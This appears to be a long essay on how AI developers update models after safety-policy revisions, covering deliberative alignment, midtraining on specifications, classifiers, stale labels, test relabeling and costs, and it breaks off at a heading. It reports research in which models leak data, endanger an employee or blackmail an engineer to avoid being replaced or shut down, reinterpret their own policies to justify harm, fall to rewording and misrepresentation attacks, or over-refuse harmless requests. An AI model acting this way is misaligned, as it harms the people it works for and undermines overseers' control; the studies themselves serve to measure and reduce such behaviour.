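In deliberative alignment, the text in the prompt determines what the generated reasoning looks like. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a long specification with a very short instruction accompanied by a few worked cases. The specification is modeled on OpenAI's and has objectives, rules, defaults and style guidelines for twelve categories of harm. The short instruction is something such as to reflect on social norms and applicable law. The paper likens the specification to statutes and the instruction with cases to precedents.

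They first put each text into the prompts of three models without training the models on it. The long specification made all three less helpful on harmless requests. One model balked when a user asked how to eliminate jobs at their company, apparently because of the word "eliminate". The long specification also made Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model, safer, but it made two Llama chat models easier to attack.

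For the training test, Jin and colleagues used each kind of text to generate reasoning and answers for 500 harmful requests, then fine-tuned two models on the results. They also trained versions on the same requests with a stock refusal as every answer. The table shows how often two attacks succeeded. In the first, another model keeps rewording the harmful request until the target model complies. The second misrepresents facts to persuade the target model.

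| Training data | Llama 3 8B, rewording | Llama 3 8B, misrepresentation | Deepthought-8B, rewording | Deepthought-8B, misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Stock refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Long specification | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Short rules with cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

The cases did better than the long specification in all four columns, with a smaller loss of helpfulness. Stock refusals were the best defense in three columns, but they made the models refuse many harmless requests.

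The second text is shorter and also includes cases, so the cases may have helped, or small models may cope badly with long documents. Both trained models had about 8 billion parameters, while OpenAI's method starts with a far stronger reasoner. Jin and colleagues' full method, CADA, adds RL and does better still, but they compared it with other ways of training on the cases, not with RL on the long specification. The study therefore doesn't show that CADA beats deliberative alignment as OpenAI practices it.

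CADA would also suit revisions that tighten a policy better than revisions that loosen it. It trains on requests that the model should refuse, with a reward of −1 if the model complies and 1 if it refuses and gives its reasoning. If a revised policy now permits health information, for example, a developer would need permitted requests and a reward for answering them.

Worked cases can also become outdated. If one shows the model declining to discuss headache remedies, it contradicts the revised health rule. A developer that generates data from cases has to reread them after each revision, as it would old demonstrations. There are far fewer cases than demonstrations, though, and each case shapes many generated examples.

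### Does the old text stay in the model?

A model trained by deliberative alignment has the old policy in its parameters, and further training on a revised version may not remove it. This risk is specific to methods that teach the model the text of the policy. After the health policy changes to allow specific advice, the model might still recall the old rule against it, reason carefully from that rule, and decline to say what helps with a tension headache.

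No published experiment seems to test directly whether a model retrained on a revised specification keeps using the old rules. Such an experiment would train a model on one specification, retrain it on a version with one rule reversed, and then count how often its reasoning cites the old rule and how often its answers follow it. The closest is OpenAI's comparison of safe completions with refusal training, but OpenAI trained a separate model on each policy, so the results don't show what happens when a single model learns one and then the other.

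The closest indirect evidence comes from Pathmanathan and Huang. They sampled eight answers to each harmful request from their trained models. For many of the requests that a model had failed, more than half of the eight answers were safe, so the model was unsure between old and new behavior. They then compared each answer with the chat model as it was before the safety training. For an answer $r$, let $h_{\text{new}}(r)$ be the trained model's internal activations, taken at the last token of the answer, and $h_{\text{old}}(r)$ the original model's. The similarity between the two is

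$$s(r) = \frac{h_{\text{new}}(r) \cdot h_{\text{old}}(r)}{\lVert h_{\text{new}}(r) \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{old}}(r) \rVert}.$$

A value near 1 means training barely changed how the model represents that answer. Unsafe answers tended to have higher values than safe ones, which suggests that the unsafe answers come from behavior the training had not displaced.

Pathmanathan and Huang chose the answer with the lowest similarity from the eight. Compared with taking a single answer, this cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge also fell by 8% and 11%. The same selection still cut attack success by 22% to 48% after an RL stage, so RL had not removed the old behavior either. The models were small, and they kept a tendency to give unsafe answers rather than a remembered rule. Still, the result shows that a model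 can learn to reason about a policy and keep its earlier habits.

Two studies tried to retrain models that researchers had deliberately made harmful, with different results. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), most fine-tuning methods had little success in making Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 safe again, and one attempt on Llama lowered its average usefulness score from 77.5 to 55.8. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), retraining three sizes of GPT-4.1 partly or fully reversed the harmful behavior in nearly every case, and the largest model recovered best. The models' descriptions of themselves changed along with their behavior.

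That last finding is mildly encouraging, because when a model's rules change, its description of them might likewise change. But the harmful behavior in these experiments came from brief fine-tuning. A policy learned through fine-tuning and a long RL run could be harder to replace.

A developer can largely avoid the effects of leftover text from the old specification by returning to the helpful-only model, which never trained on that text, and repeating all the safety training with the revised version. This costs more than briefly training the deployed model further, which is the cheapest kind of update but the most exposed to leftover text. If the developer publishes its specification, old rules may still reach the model through pretraining. For example, the web text that OpenAI uses to pretrain its later models could well include Model Spec rules that it has since dropped.

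Leftover text should at least be easier to detect in a reasoning model than old behavior is in an ordinary one. The developer can sample the model's reasoning on health questions and have a grader look for the old rule, quoted or paraphrased. The same search works on the training data, where it can catch examples from other categories whose reasoning cites the old health rule in passing, such as a self-harm conversation about medication. The developer would otherwise keep those examples because the rules for their category hadn't changed.

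## Detailed rules versus general principles

Every way of updating a model starts from the policy text, which a developer can write as detailed rules or general principles. Mu and colleagues checked answers against 21 narrow propositions, while Bai and colleagues used about ten broad principles. The choice affects how often the policy needs editing and how easily the developer can tell whether an edit worked.

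### One health policy written two ways

The invented health policy, which allows general information but no diagnoses or individual doses, is a detailed rule. The developer could instead have written a principle that the model should help people understand their health and leave decisions to a clinician when they depend on facts it can't check.

The two versions agree on most requests. Under either one, the model explains what usually helps with a tension headache, and it declines to say how many tablets someone should take for back pain, because the right number depends on their other medicines and medical history. The versions differ when a parent asks which row of a dosing chart applies to their child. The rule doesn't settle this case until somebody amends it. The principle probably lets the model read out the row, because the chart already fixes the dose and the parent has supplied the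 child's weight. But the model can't check whether the child has already had another medicine with the same ingredient, so a cautious reader of the principle might decline.

New cases like this keep turning up (a home test kit, a watch that reports an irregular heartbeat), and each may require an amendment to the rule. The amendments are easy to make. To let the model repeat a printed dose, the developer adds one exception, gives the grader a matching proposition such as "states a dose that is not in the user's text", and looks up the old examples that mention doses. The principle may not need editing. But if the model declines these requests and the developer wants it to help, the only text to edit is a sentence that also applies to every other health question.

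It is also harder to confirm that an edit to a principle took effect. A new exception should change one kind of answer a great deal. If the share of parents who get the printed dose goes from 5% to 95%, ten test answers before the edit and ten after would show it. A reworded principle might raise the share of suitably helpful answers to all health questions from 60% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

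$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

test answers from each version of the model, or roughly 350 here. This assumes a perfect grader. If the grader misjudges 15% of answers at random, it will measure 57% and 64%, and the number rises to about 760. A grader is also more likely to make mistakes about "suitably helpful" than about whether an answer contains a number.

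### The case for each

Mu and colleagues object to general constitutions because an instruction to pick the less harmful answer leaves the model to decide what is harmful. They argue that a real product needs detailed policies on what to refuse and in what style.

Anthropic has moved the other way. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that Claude's earlier constitution focused on explicit principles and guardrails rather than situational judgment. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes its replacement as teaching the chatbot how to think as well as what to do. The reasoning is that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in situations the rule doesn't cover, where a model that knows only the rule will struggle. The opposing view is that explicit rules cover more cases and that values are too vague to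 constrain a model in unfamiliar ones.

The disagreement is about what a trained model does with a request unlike any in its training data. If Anthropic is right, a developer with a well-explained policy can leave many new cases to the model. If it is wrong, the developer makes fewer edits but has to collect corrections each time the model judges badly. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Spec Midtraining* that developers have largely settled such questions by philosophical argument, and they ran experiments instead.

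### Identical cheese data, different values

Model spec midtraining adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on varied synthetic documents that discuss its specification, including the reasons for it. The model then goes through ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations.

For the first experiment, the researchers wrote two specifications that contained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One attributed the preferences to a liking for things that are affordable and easy to get, and the other to a liking for things associated with American culture. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not yet had any chat training, each on documents about a different specification. Then they fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

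The two models learned different values. The first preferred more affordable items in areas the fine-tuning did not cover, such as art, transportation and fashion. The second was more likely to endorse pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and on general conversations, but not on the cheese data, showed the intended values less strongly, so the cheese demonstrations also contributed.

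Some old training data is ambiguous in the same way. A demonstration in which the model declines to set a dose for back pain is correct under both the old and new health rules, so the model could learn either rule from it alone. Documents that explain the new rule might lead the model to learn that one, which would let the developer keep the demonstration.

The result doesn't extend to most stale labels, because they contradict the new policy. A refusal to say what helps with a headache, for example, contradicts the new health policy, whereas the cheese conversations were consistent with both specifications. The experiment had no demonstrations that contradicted the documents, so it can't show which the model would follow.

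It also suggests a risk for developers who treat explanations as harmless commentary. The two models formed different opinions on subjects unrelated to cheese because of the reasons they had read. A developer that rewrites the reason for a rule but not the rule itself could therefore change the model's behavior on other subjects, and a check limited to the rule's own category would miss the change.

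### A comparison with deliberative alignment

The second experiment tested whether the method works on a safety problem. The model acts as an email agent at a company and learns from messages that it may be replaced. It can prevent this through harmful actions such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote a specification that explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. The specification also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

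The demonstrations were simple, single-exchange conversations, very different from the email task. One baseline fine-tuned the model on these conversations along with written reasoning, as in the supervised stage of deliberative alignment. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions.

| Model | Before | Deliberative-alignment baseline | Midtraining plus fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
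| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Midtraining did better on both models, and it also beat this baseline when the demonstrations that followed it contained no reasoning. But the baseline leaves out the reinforcement learning stage, so the table doesn't show that midtraining beats the full method. The gap on Qwen3 was fairly small, and it disappeared when Li, Wichers and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations. They tried between 1,250 and 80,000, and at the top of that range both approaches brought Qwen3's rate close to zero.

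With midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same rate. Qwen3 needed about 10 times fewer if the demonstrations included reasoning and 60 times fewer if they did not. But every midtraining run also used 41 million tokens of synthetic documents (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). For 1,250 demonstrations to contain that much text, each would have to be almost 33,000 tokens long. Midtraining therefore reduces the number of examples of correct behavior that a developer has to produce and check, but probably increases the total amount of training text.

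### Explanations or more rules

Li, Wichers and colleagues then compared ways of writing the specification. They started with five rules stated without explanation. One expanded version added the reasons and values behind each rule. A second expanded version, about as long, split each rule into many subrules. They trained the Qwen models on each version with the same amount of data and reran the email-agent tests.

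Expanding the rules with either subrules or explanations reduced harmful behavior. The clearest difference was in policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, this occurred in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. On Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

This supports Anthropic's position only in part, because adding rules helped too. It is evidence against using a short list of bare rules, which is the easiest kind of document to maintain. Of the two expanded versions, the one with subrules probably needs more upkeep, since each subrule is another line that a revision can contradict. The explanations can also become outdated, though presumably less often, because a developer changes what it allows more often than it changes its reasons.

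The test also differs from most content decisions because the model has an incentive to leak data to save itself and needs a reason not to. To decide whether to read out a row of a dosing chart, a model needs the developer's preferred answer, which a subrule can state directly.

### Training Claude on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used related methods to try to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where it might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

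The researchers first trained the model on cases like the test. They had Claude generate scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. Training on these reduced the rate of misbehavior on the test only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to act transparently and defer to human decisions, and removed those instructions before training. The AI in these transcripts reasoned more about its values, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. With about 85 million tokens of this data, the rate fell to about 1%.

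But training on these cases did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it.

Training on ethical advice carried over better. In this data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude helps them think it through. Three million tokens of it improved the test result as much as the 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of the audit.

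Claude wrote this data from the constitution. The pipeline splits the constitution into sections, creates a scenario, and drafts a response. Claude then rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrites the response to fit it. Without that rewrite, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. A developer that revised one section could rerun the pipeline for that section alone, and 3 million tokens is a small amount of data to replace.

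Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not involve blackmail, but the share of tests in which the model resorted to blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In tests on Haiku-class models, the improvement from the documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

In these experiments, models that recalled the constitution's content more accurately also behaved better on the blackmail test, which suggests that they had done more than memorize it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this was still true of Claude Opus 4.5. If a developer asks a retrained model to state the new policy, a correct answer is therefore weaker evidence that the update worked than it might seem.

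### Could new documents replace new labels?

After a revision, a developer could have a model rewrite the explanatory documents, train on the new versions, and produce far fewer new demonstrations. Neither study tested this, because neither changed a policy on a deployed model, though the 40-fold saving on Qwen2.5 makes it look attractive. Li, Wichers and colleagues taught open models a specification that was new to them. Kutasov and colleagues applied their techniques to every production Claude model from Opus 4.5 on, but report no case of moving a model from one version of a policy to the next.

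Midtraining on the documents comes before fine-tuning, so a developer that followed the standard order would have to repeat all the later training after each revision. In the agent tests, Li, Wichers and colleagues instead gave the documents to Qwen models that had already had chat training, and the method still worked. This is closer to a real update, but those models had no earlier specification of this kind to unlearn. Documents that teach the old reasons could leave traces in a model, just as old specification text could after deliberative alignment.

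The better approach probably depends on how broad the revision is. Kutasov and colleagues think that training directly on the cases of interest makes sense for narrow problems, such as a weakness to one jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). Allowing the model to repeat a printed dose is a similarly narrow change, and a few hundred new examples would teach it more reliably than an essay on the purpose of health advice. Explanatory documents seem better suited to a change in attitude across many categories, where nobody could list all the requests to relabel.

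### OpenAI's October 2026 reorganization

OpenAI moved partly toward general principles on 29 October 2026, when it reorganized the Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

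OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance. Style should now adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Demonstrations that follow a retired style rule are mostly still acceptable, since they show a style that some users will like. Preference pairs are more of a problem when one answer won only because it followed a retired rule. The label then favors that style for everyone, and a reward model trained on it would work against the new guidance.

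After OpenAI has dealt with those pairs, it should need to change its style data less often, because fewer style rules remain. But it will need a different kind of data, in which the same request gets different answers depending on who is asking and what they have said before. A new subsection of the Spec covers how the model should use such context. Some precise limits remain. For example, a user can ask the model to argue one side of a question, but the model shouldn't take a side just because it guesses that the user would like it to.

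The changes to the rest of the Spec probably affect training data less than its new structure suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The strictest prohibitions are the same, the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users is essentially unchanged, and the five values are still rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character. Many edits only move or reword passages. A developer that regenerated its data after every edit would redo a lot of work for little change in behavior, so it first has to separate the edits that change a rule from those that don't.

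That sorting can be difficult. The old Spec put the principle on controlling the side effects of the model's actions at root level, where neither users nor developers can override it. The new Spec puts it at user level, where users can override it. As written, this change makes a demonstration stale if it shows the model refusing a user's explicit instruction to accept a side effect. But Mowshowitz reports Claude Opus's answer that the change made no functional difference, given what users could already do. If that answer is right, no label needs to change.

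Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. In training, examples are the most direct way to show a grader or a data-generating model how to apply a general value, so if they cover only easy cases, the hard ones depend on the judgment of whichever model reads the Spec. The reorganization also gives no reason to expect OpenAI's unpublished internal rules to change less often.

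OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, and it is exploring new training methods to teach them the values. Success will depend on how well this training carries over to new situations. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a bigger problem for principles than for rules. A developer that edits a rule can generate data for the requests the rule names, but one that edits a principle relies on the model to apply the change to requests its training data doesn't cover.

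## What must be updated whichever method is used

Whether a developer writes its policy as rules or principles, it must identify which requests the policy covers and test whether the retrained model follows it. Both tasks depend on material that people labeled or checked under the old policy. Writing new demonstrations, editing scoring rules or regenerating data does not update that material.

### The classifier that sorts requests

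Mu and colleagues assume the developer already has an automatic classifier that detects requests for unsafe content, and warn that a developer without one may need extra labeling. They used their classifier to assemble the requests for both the human-data baseline and the RBR. Deliberative alignment also starts from what OpenAI calls "safety-categorized prompts".

In both newer methods, a request's category determines which rules or which part of the specification applies to it. Suppose a developer loosens its health rule, but the classifier still puts every health question into one category marked for hard refusal. A question about tension headaches then gets the hard-refusal rules, and the model still receives its highest reward for refusing, however well the developer wrote the new rule.

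Ordinary classifier errors cause the same damage on a smaller scale. The automatic labels of Mu and colleagues marked 2,855 training requests as ones to answer, but human labelers wanted some kind of refusal for about 430 of them. The RBR rewarded the model for answering those requests.

Reclassifying requests also changes the ratio of refusals to answers in the training data. By the human labels, Mu and colleagues had 2,679 requests to refuse firmly and 2,679 to answer. When they varied that ratio, they found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. If a policy revision moved 500 requests from firm refusal to answering, the data would have about two refusals for every three answers, which could make the model less cautious on subjects the revision didn't cover.

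An outdated classifier can also make its own mistakes hard to detect. Mu and colleagues used their classifier to choose training requests, check synthetic answers, pick the 790 unsafe WildChat requests for testing, and, along with two other tools, score the answers to those requests. If the classifier missed a newly forbidden kind of request, that kind would be missing from both the training data and the test.

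The classifier's own training labels also go stale. Ji and colleagues first fine-tune their advertising classifier on a gold set combined with data drawn from the historical labels, so that stale labels don't outweigh the new rule. The model then acts as a "Prosecutor" that challenges old labels that conflict with the new policy.

A developer can avoid some of this work by using a classifier that reads the policy text each time. The one in *BabelSafe* sorts users' requests much better than it judges answers. It caught between 96% and 99% of the violating requests, but it also flagged 18% to 19% of the permitted requests in the benchmark's refined set. In chatbot training, those errors would lead to over-refusals.

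Such a classifier depends on a clear policy. *CoPE* requires policies that produce rater agreement of at least 0.9. To find unclear wording, its developers had Claude 3 Opus reword a draft policy and checked whether any labels changed.

*PolicyMem* (2026) describes a safety classifier that stores policies as entries in a memory and adds entries for each new policy. With only the new entries, the classifier gave a strong signal that content violated a policy but was poor at identifying which one (0.271 on a measure where 1 is perfect). With 50 examples per new policy, it reached 93% of the score of a version trained on all the policies together. The signal alone might be enough for a filter that only blocks bad content, but a developer training a chatbot also needs to identify the policy, because it determines which rules apply.

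### The answers that people labeled to check the graders

Mu and colleagues used 351 of their 518 hand-labeled answers to tune the grader's prompts and held back 167 to test them. Many of those labels would still be correct after a policy revision, since whether an answer contains an apology doesn't depend on the policy. Labels for disallowed content do depend on it, so people would have to reread every answer in the affected categories to update them.

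The set may also have too few answers near the new boundary. Suppose 20 of them involve the revised rule, and the grader gets 18 right. Its true accuracy on that rule could be from about 70% to 97%. Larger graders make fewer mistakes, but a developer still needs labeled answers to measure how many. Mu and colleagues also used the hand-labeled set to choose the cutoffs that turn the grader's probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts for the evaluation. A stale label could therefore distort both the reward and the score meant to check it.

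A specification needs the same kind of check. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how well models follow the Model Spec. The test has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses, and each prompt has a short rubric defining compliance in that case. To check the rubrics, the researchers wrote hypothetical answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and compared those labels with the grader's verdicts. Where the two differed, someone worked out whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong. Guo and Wolfe say the grader should in theory need only the Spec, but in practice the rubrics made it more accurate. A change to one clause means rechecking the rubrics that mention it, and Guo and Wolfe expect to keep changing the dataset as the Spec changes.

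### Tests written for the old policy

Researchers at OpenAI labeled the main test set for the RBR experiments by hand, using the content policy's categories. It has 588 requests to answer, 565 that call for a hard refusal and 185 that call for a soft refusal, with each type spread about evenly over its categories. A revision that allowed one of the three hard-refusal categories would therefore change the right answer for around 190 of the 1,338 requests, or 14%.

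If nobody relabels the test sets, a model that follows the new policy will score worse than the one it replaces. For example, a test might have 1,000 requests, including 100 general health questions that the old policy disallowed and the new one allows. The old model follows the old policy 95% of the time, and the fully updated model follows the new policy 95% of the time. A half-updated model does just as well on the other 900 requests but answers only 50 of the health questions.

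| Model | Score on the old test | Score after relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| Half-updated model | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Fully updated model | 86.0% | 95.0% |

If a model follows its own policy on a share $a$ of requests, and the revision reverses the right answer on a share $s$ of the test, its score on the old test is

$$a(1-s) + (1-a)s.$$

A developer that used the old test to choose between versions would pick the one that had learned least of the new policy.

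When a revision is narrow, the developer needs a separate test made up of requests it affects, as well as the relabeled test. If the revision changed the labels of only 10 of the 1,000 requests, the old model would score 94.1% on the relabeled test and the fully updated one 95.0%. That difference is close to the statistical error, so the developer might not notice an update that had failed completely.

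Public tests also need to be filtered to match the policy. Mu and colleagues used only 198 of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest because the other 52 fell outside the scope of their content policy. Changing that scope would change which requests belong in the test, so scores from before and after the change would no longer be comparable.

OpenAI's published evaluations change in similar ways. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged its separate tests for hate and harassment and renamed "violence" to "gore" without otherwise changing it. OpenAI also created new evaluation sets when it worked with more than 170 mental health experts to change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

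### Regression tests

A developer also has to check that the update did not change the model's behavior in other areas. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant on the same requests and compared the results with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the requests on which the two models got different verdicts. Suppose there are 45 such requests, and the new model is worse on 30 and better on 15. If the models were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on gore and on sexual content.

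The developer can't tell from the test score alone why it changed. OpenAI explains that its main safety metric for GPT-5.4 Thinking counts answers that are not disallowed "under the relevant OpenAI policy". If a policy on gore were loosened but the grader still used the old text, a model that had been successfully updated would appear less safe.

Over-refusal is likely to appear first in neighboring categories, and public tests can miss it. The human-data model of Mu and colleagues refused 4.5% of the XSTest requests but 15.6% of the researchers' own set of permitted requests, which included cases close to the policy's boundaries. A developer that tightens its rule on doses should therefore write its own harmless test requests about doses, such as a question about how a pharmacist checks a dose.

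Mu and colleagues also tested general ability on MMLU, where the RBR model scored 74.4% and the helpful-only model 75.9%, each with a standard error of almost a point. They fairly call the results comparable, but the test could easily have missed a one-point loss. Results after RL also vary a lot, so for their main scores they averaged five checkpoints from near the end of training. A regression test on a single checkpoint may reflect that variation rather than an effect of the update.

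Old behavior can return when users try to elicit it, as the fictional-story attacks on TRACE showed, and a reasoning model may still recall the old policy text. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. Saved jailbreaks like these also have to be reviewed after a policy revision. If one was a trick for getting general health information, and the new policy allows that information, an answer no longer counts as a failure.

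### Forgetting after later training

Training continues after a policy update and can undo the update's effect on the model, even if the policy stays the same. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier skill while learning a new one, and warns that even harmless new data can make a model less safe. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives one explanation from earlier research, that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and later training can easily change this effect.

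The same paper also cites a finding that safety suffers more when training on a task follows safety training than when it comes first. This suggests putting the policy update last and rerunning the update's tests after any later training, for example on coding.

Replay, a standard defense against forgetting, mixes some earlier data into each new round of training. After a policy revision, that data can include refusals that the new policy forbids, and replaying them would teach the model the old rule again. The developer has to remove these stale examples first. Sen Sharma and colleagues used a grader for this sorting.

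The evidence on successive policy updates comes mostly from classifiers. *PolicyMem* learned five sets of policies one after another, and by the end its scores on the first four had dropped by an average of only 1.6%. The *BabelSafe* classifier also did about as well on its first rules as on later ones. Both studies added rules, but neither tested a rule that reversed an earlier one, where the model has to forget the old rule and keep the rest. A developer could avoid this problem by going back to an earlier model, which is also the remedy for leftover policy text, but would then have to repeat the later training.

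### From a published policy to a model that follows it

Wu and colleagues argue that models lag behind policy changes because developers must first turn each new policy into training data. This explains only part of the delay. Developers who trained a model directly on the policy text would still need a current classifier and current tests, and the checking also takes time.

OpenAI aims to keep the Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models, but sometimes the model comes first. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT's default model trained to respond better to users in distress. It did not publish the Spec's new guidance on delusions and mania until 27 October.

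Compliance scores show that models do not fully catch up with changes to the Spec. Guo and Wolfe found that GPT-4o followed the Spec in 72% of their tests, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. They say some of the rise is expected, because the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. Their prompts are simple and not adversarial, so compliance is probably lower when users try to elicit violations. To separate failures caused by delay from other failures, a study would have to score each model against both the current Spec and the version it was trained on.

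There is less outside evidence. *SpecEval* (2025), which its authors call the first systematic audit of models against their own providers' specifications, found significant gaps. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* concludes that model behavior and developers' training practices provide some evidence of adherence, but that much is missing.

A gap can last much longer than three months, as OpenAI's rules for teenagers show. Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that, ten months after OpenAI added its principles for users under 18 to the Spec, the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that guardrails in OpenAI's product for teenagers weren't working as promised. That product includes safeguards outside the model, so the failures may not all come from training.

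In October 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, and he defended the decision against critics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The company planned to launch the feature in December, postponed it to early 2026 and then shelved it in March.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times, describes two training problems. Engineers found it harder than expected to get reliable sexual content from models that had been trained to avoid it. When they trained on data that included such content, the models also wrote about illegal acts such as incest, which the policy change was not meant to allow, and those answers were hard to filter out.

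The new rule also depended on the user's age, so OpenAI needed an age classifier for users as well as a classifier for requests. The Next Web puts the age classifier's error rate at about 10%. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it misclassified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. Retraining the chatbot by any of the three methods would not have fixed these errors.

Besides the training problems, the plan was delayed because advisers objected to it and some investors saw little to gain from it. OpenAI said in March that the feature was on hold indefinitely, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that in September the feature had no launch date and the old restrictions still applied.

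Tightening a rule can be much faster, because a developer can enforce the stricter policy with a filter outside the model before retraining it. When GPT-5.6 Sol did not match its predecessor on disallowed sexual content, OpenAI added a system-level safeguard to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. A filter does not help with a looser policy, because it can only block answers, and the model still has to learn to write the ones the new policy allows.

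## The cost of one policy change by each method

Comparisons between updating methods often count only human labels, but a developer also pays people to write and test rules, runs models, retrains and checks the result. The cost of one policy revision is roughly

$$C = N\,p\,r + H\,w + M + T + E.$$

$N$ is the number of items that people label, $p$ the price of one label, and $r$ a rework factor, so that $r = 1.25$ means a quarter of the labels have to be collected twice. $H$ is the number of expert hours spent writing and testing rules, and $w$ the cost of an hour. $M$ covers model calls for generating and grading, $T$ training compute, and $E$ evaluation. A model call that reads $t_{\text{in}}$ tokens and writes $t_{\text{out}}$ costs

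$$\frac{t_{\text{in}}\,a + t_{\text{out}}\,b}{10^6},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the prices of a million input and output tokens.

### Prices

In late November 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, listed standard rates from $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (GPT-6 Luna) to $10 and $50 (GPT-6 Astra). In October, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed rates for its newer models from $1 and $5 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to $10 and $50 (Claude Fable 5.1), with half off for work that can wait in a batch. At these standard rates, a grading call that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300 costs between 0.035 and 3.5 cents.

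These prices also fall quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI would cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20. Four months later, that model's successor, GPT-6 Luna, cost half that or less.

Human labels are much harder to price. Mu and colleagues don't report what a rating cost them, and Sen Sharma and colleagues call large-scale re-annotation "economically prohibitive" without giving a price per label. The $5 per label used here is an assumption, based on a trained annotator who costs $60 an hour, including overhead, and needs 20 minutes to sample and rate four answers and supply an ideal one. A range of $2 to $10 seems plausible.

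| Item | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating of one answer | $5 | Assumed |
| Rework factor for human labels | 1.25 | Assumed |
| Expert hour | $150 | Assumed |
| GPU-hour | $3 | Assumed |
| Million tokens, input and output | $2 and $10 | List price of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Grading one answer against a policy | $0.007 | Assumes 2,000 tokens in, 300 out |
| Generating one answer from a policy | $0.014 | Assumes 2,000 tokens in, 1,000 out |
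| Checking one proposition | $0.002 | Assumes 1,000 tokens in, 1 out |
| Evaluation | 40 expert hours ($6,000) | Assumed |

In the best-known comparison, Mu and colleagues' human baseline used about 26,800 ratings and their rule-based reward (RBR) used 518 hand-labeled answers, a ratio of about 52. At these prices, the ratings cost $134,000. If a researcher needs five minutes to judge all 21 propositions for one answer, each answer costs $12.50 and all 518 cost about $6,500. The human baseline's labels therefore cost about 21 times as much as the RBR's.

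### The health revision, method by method

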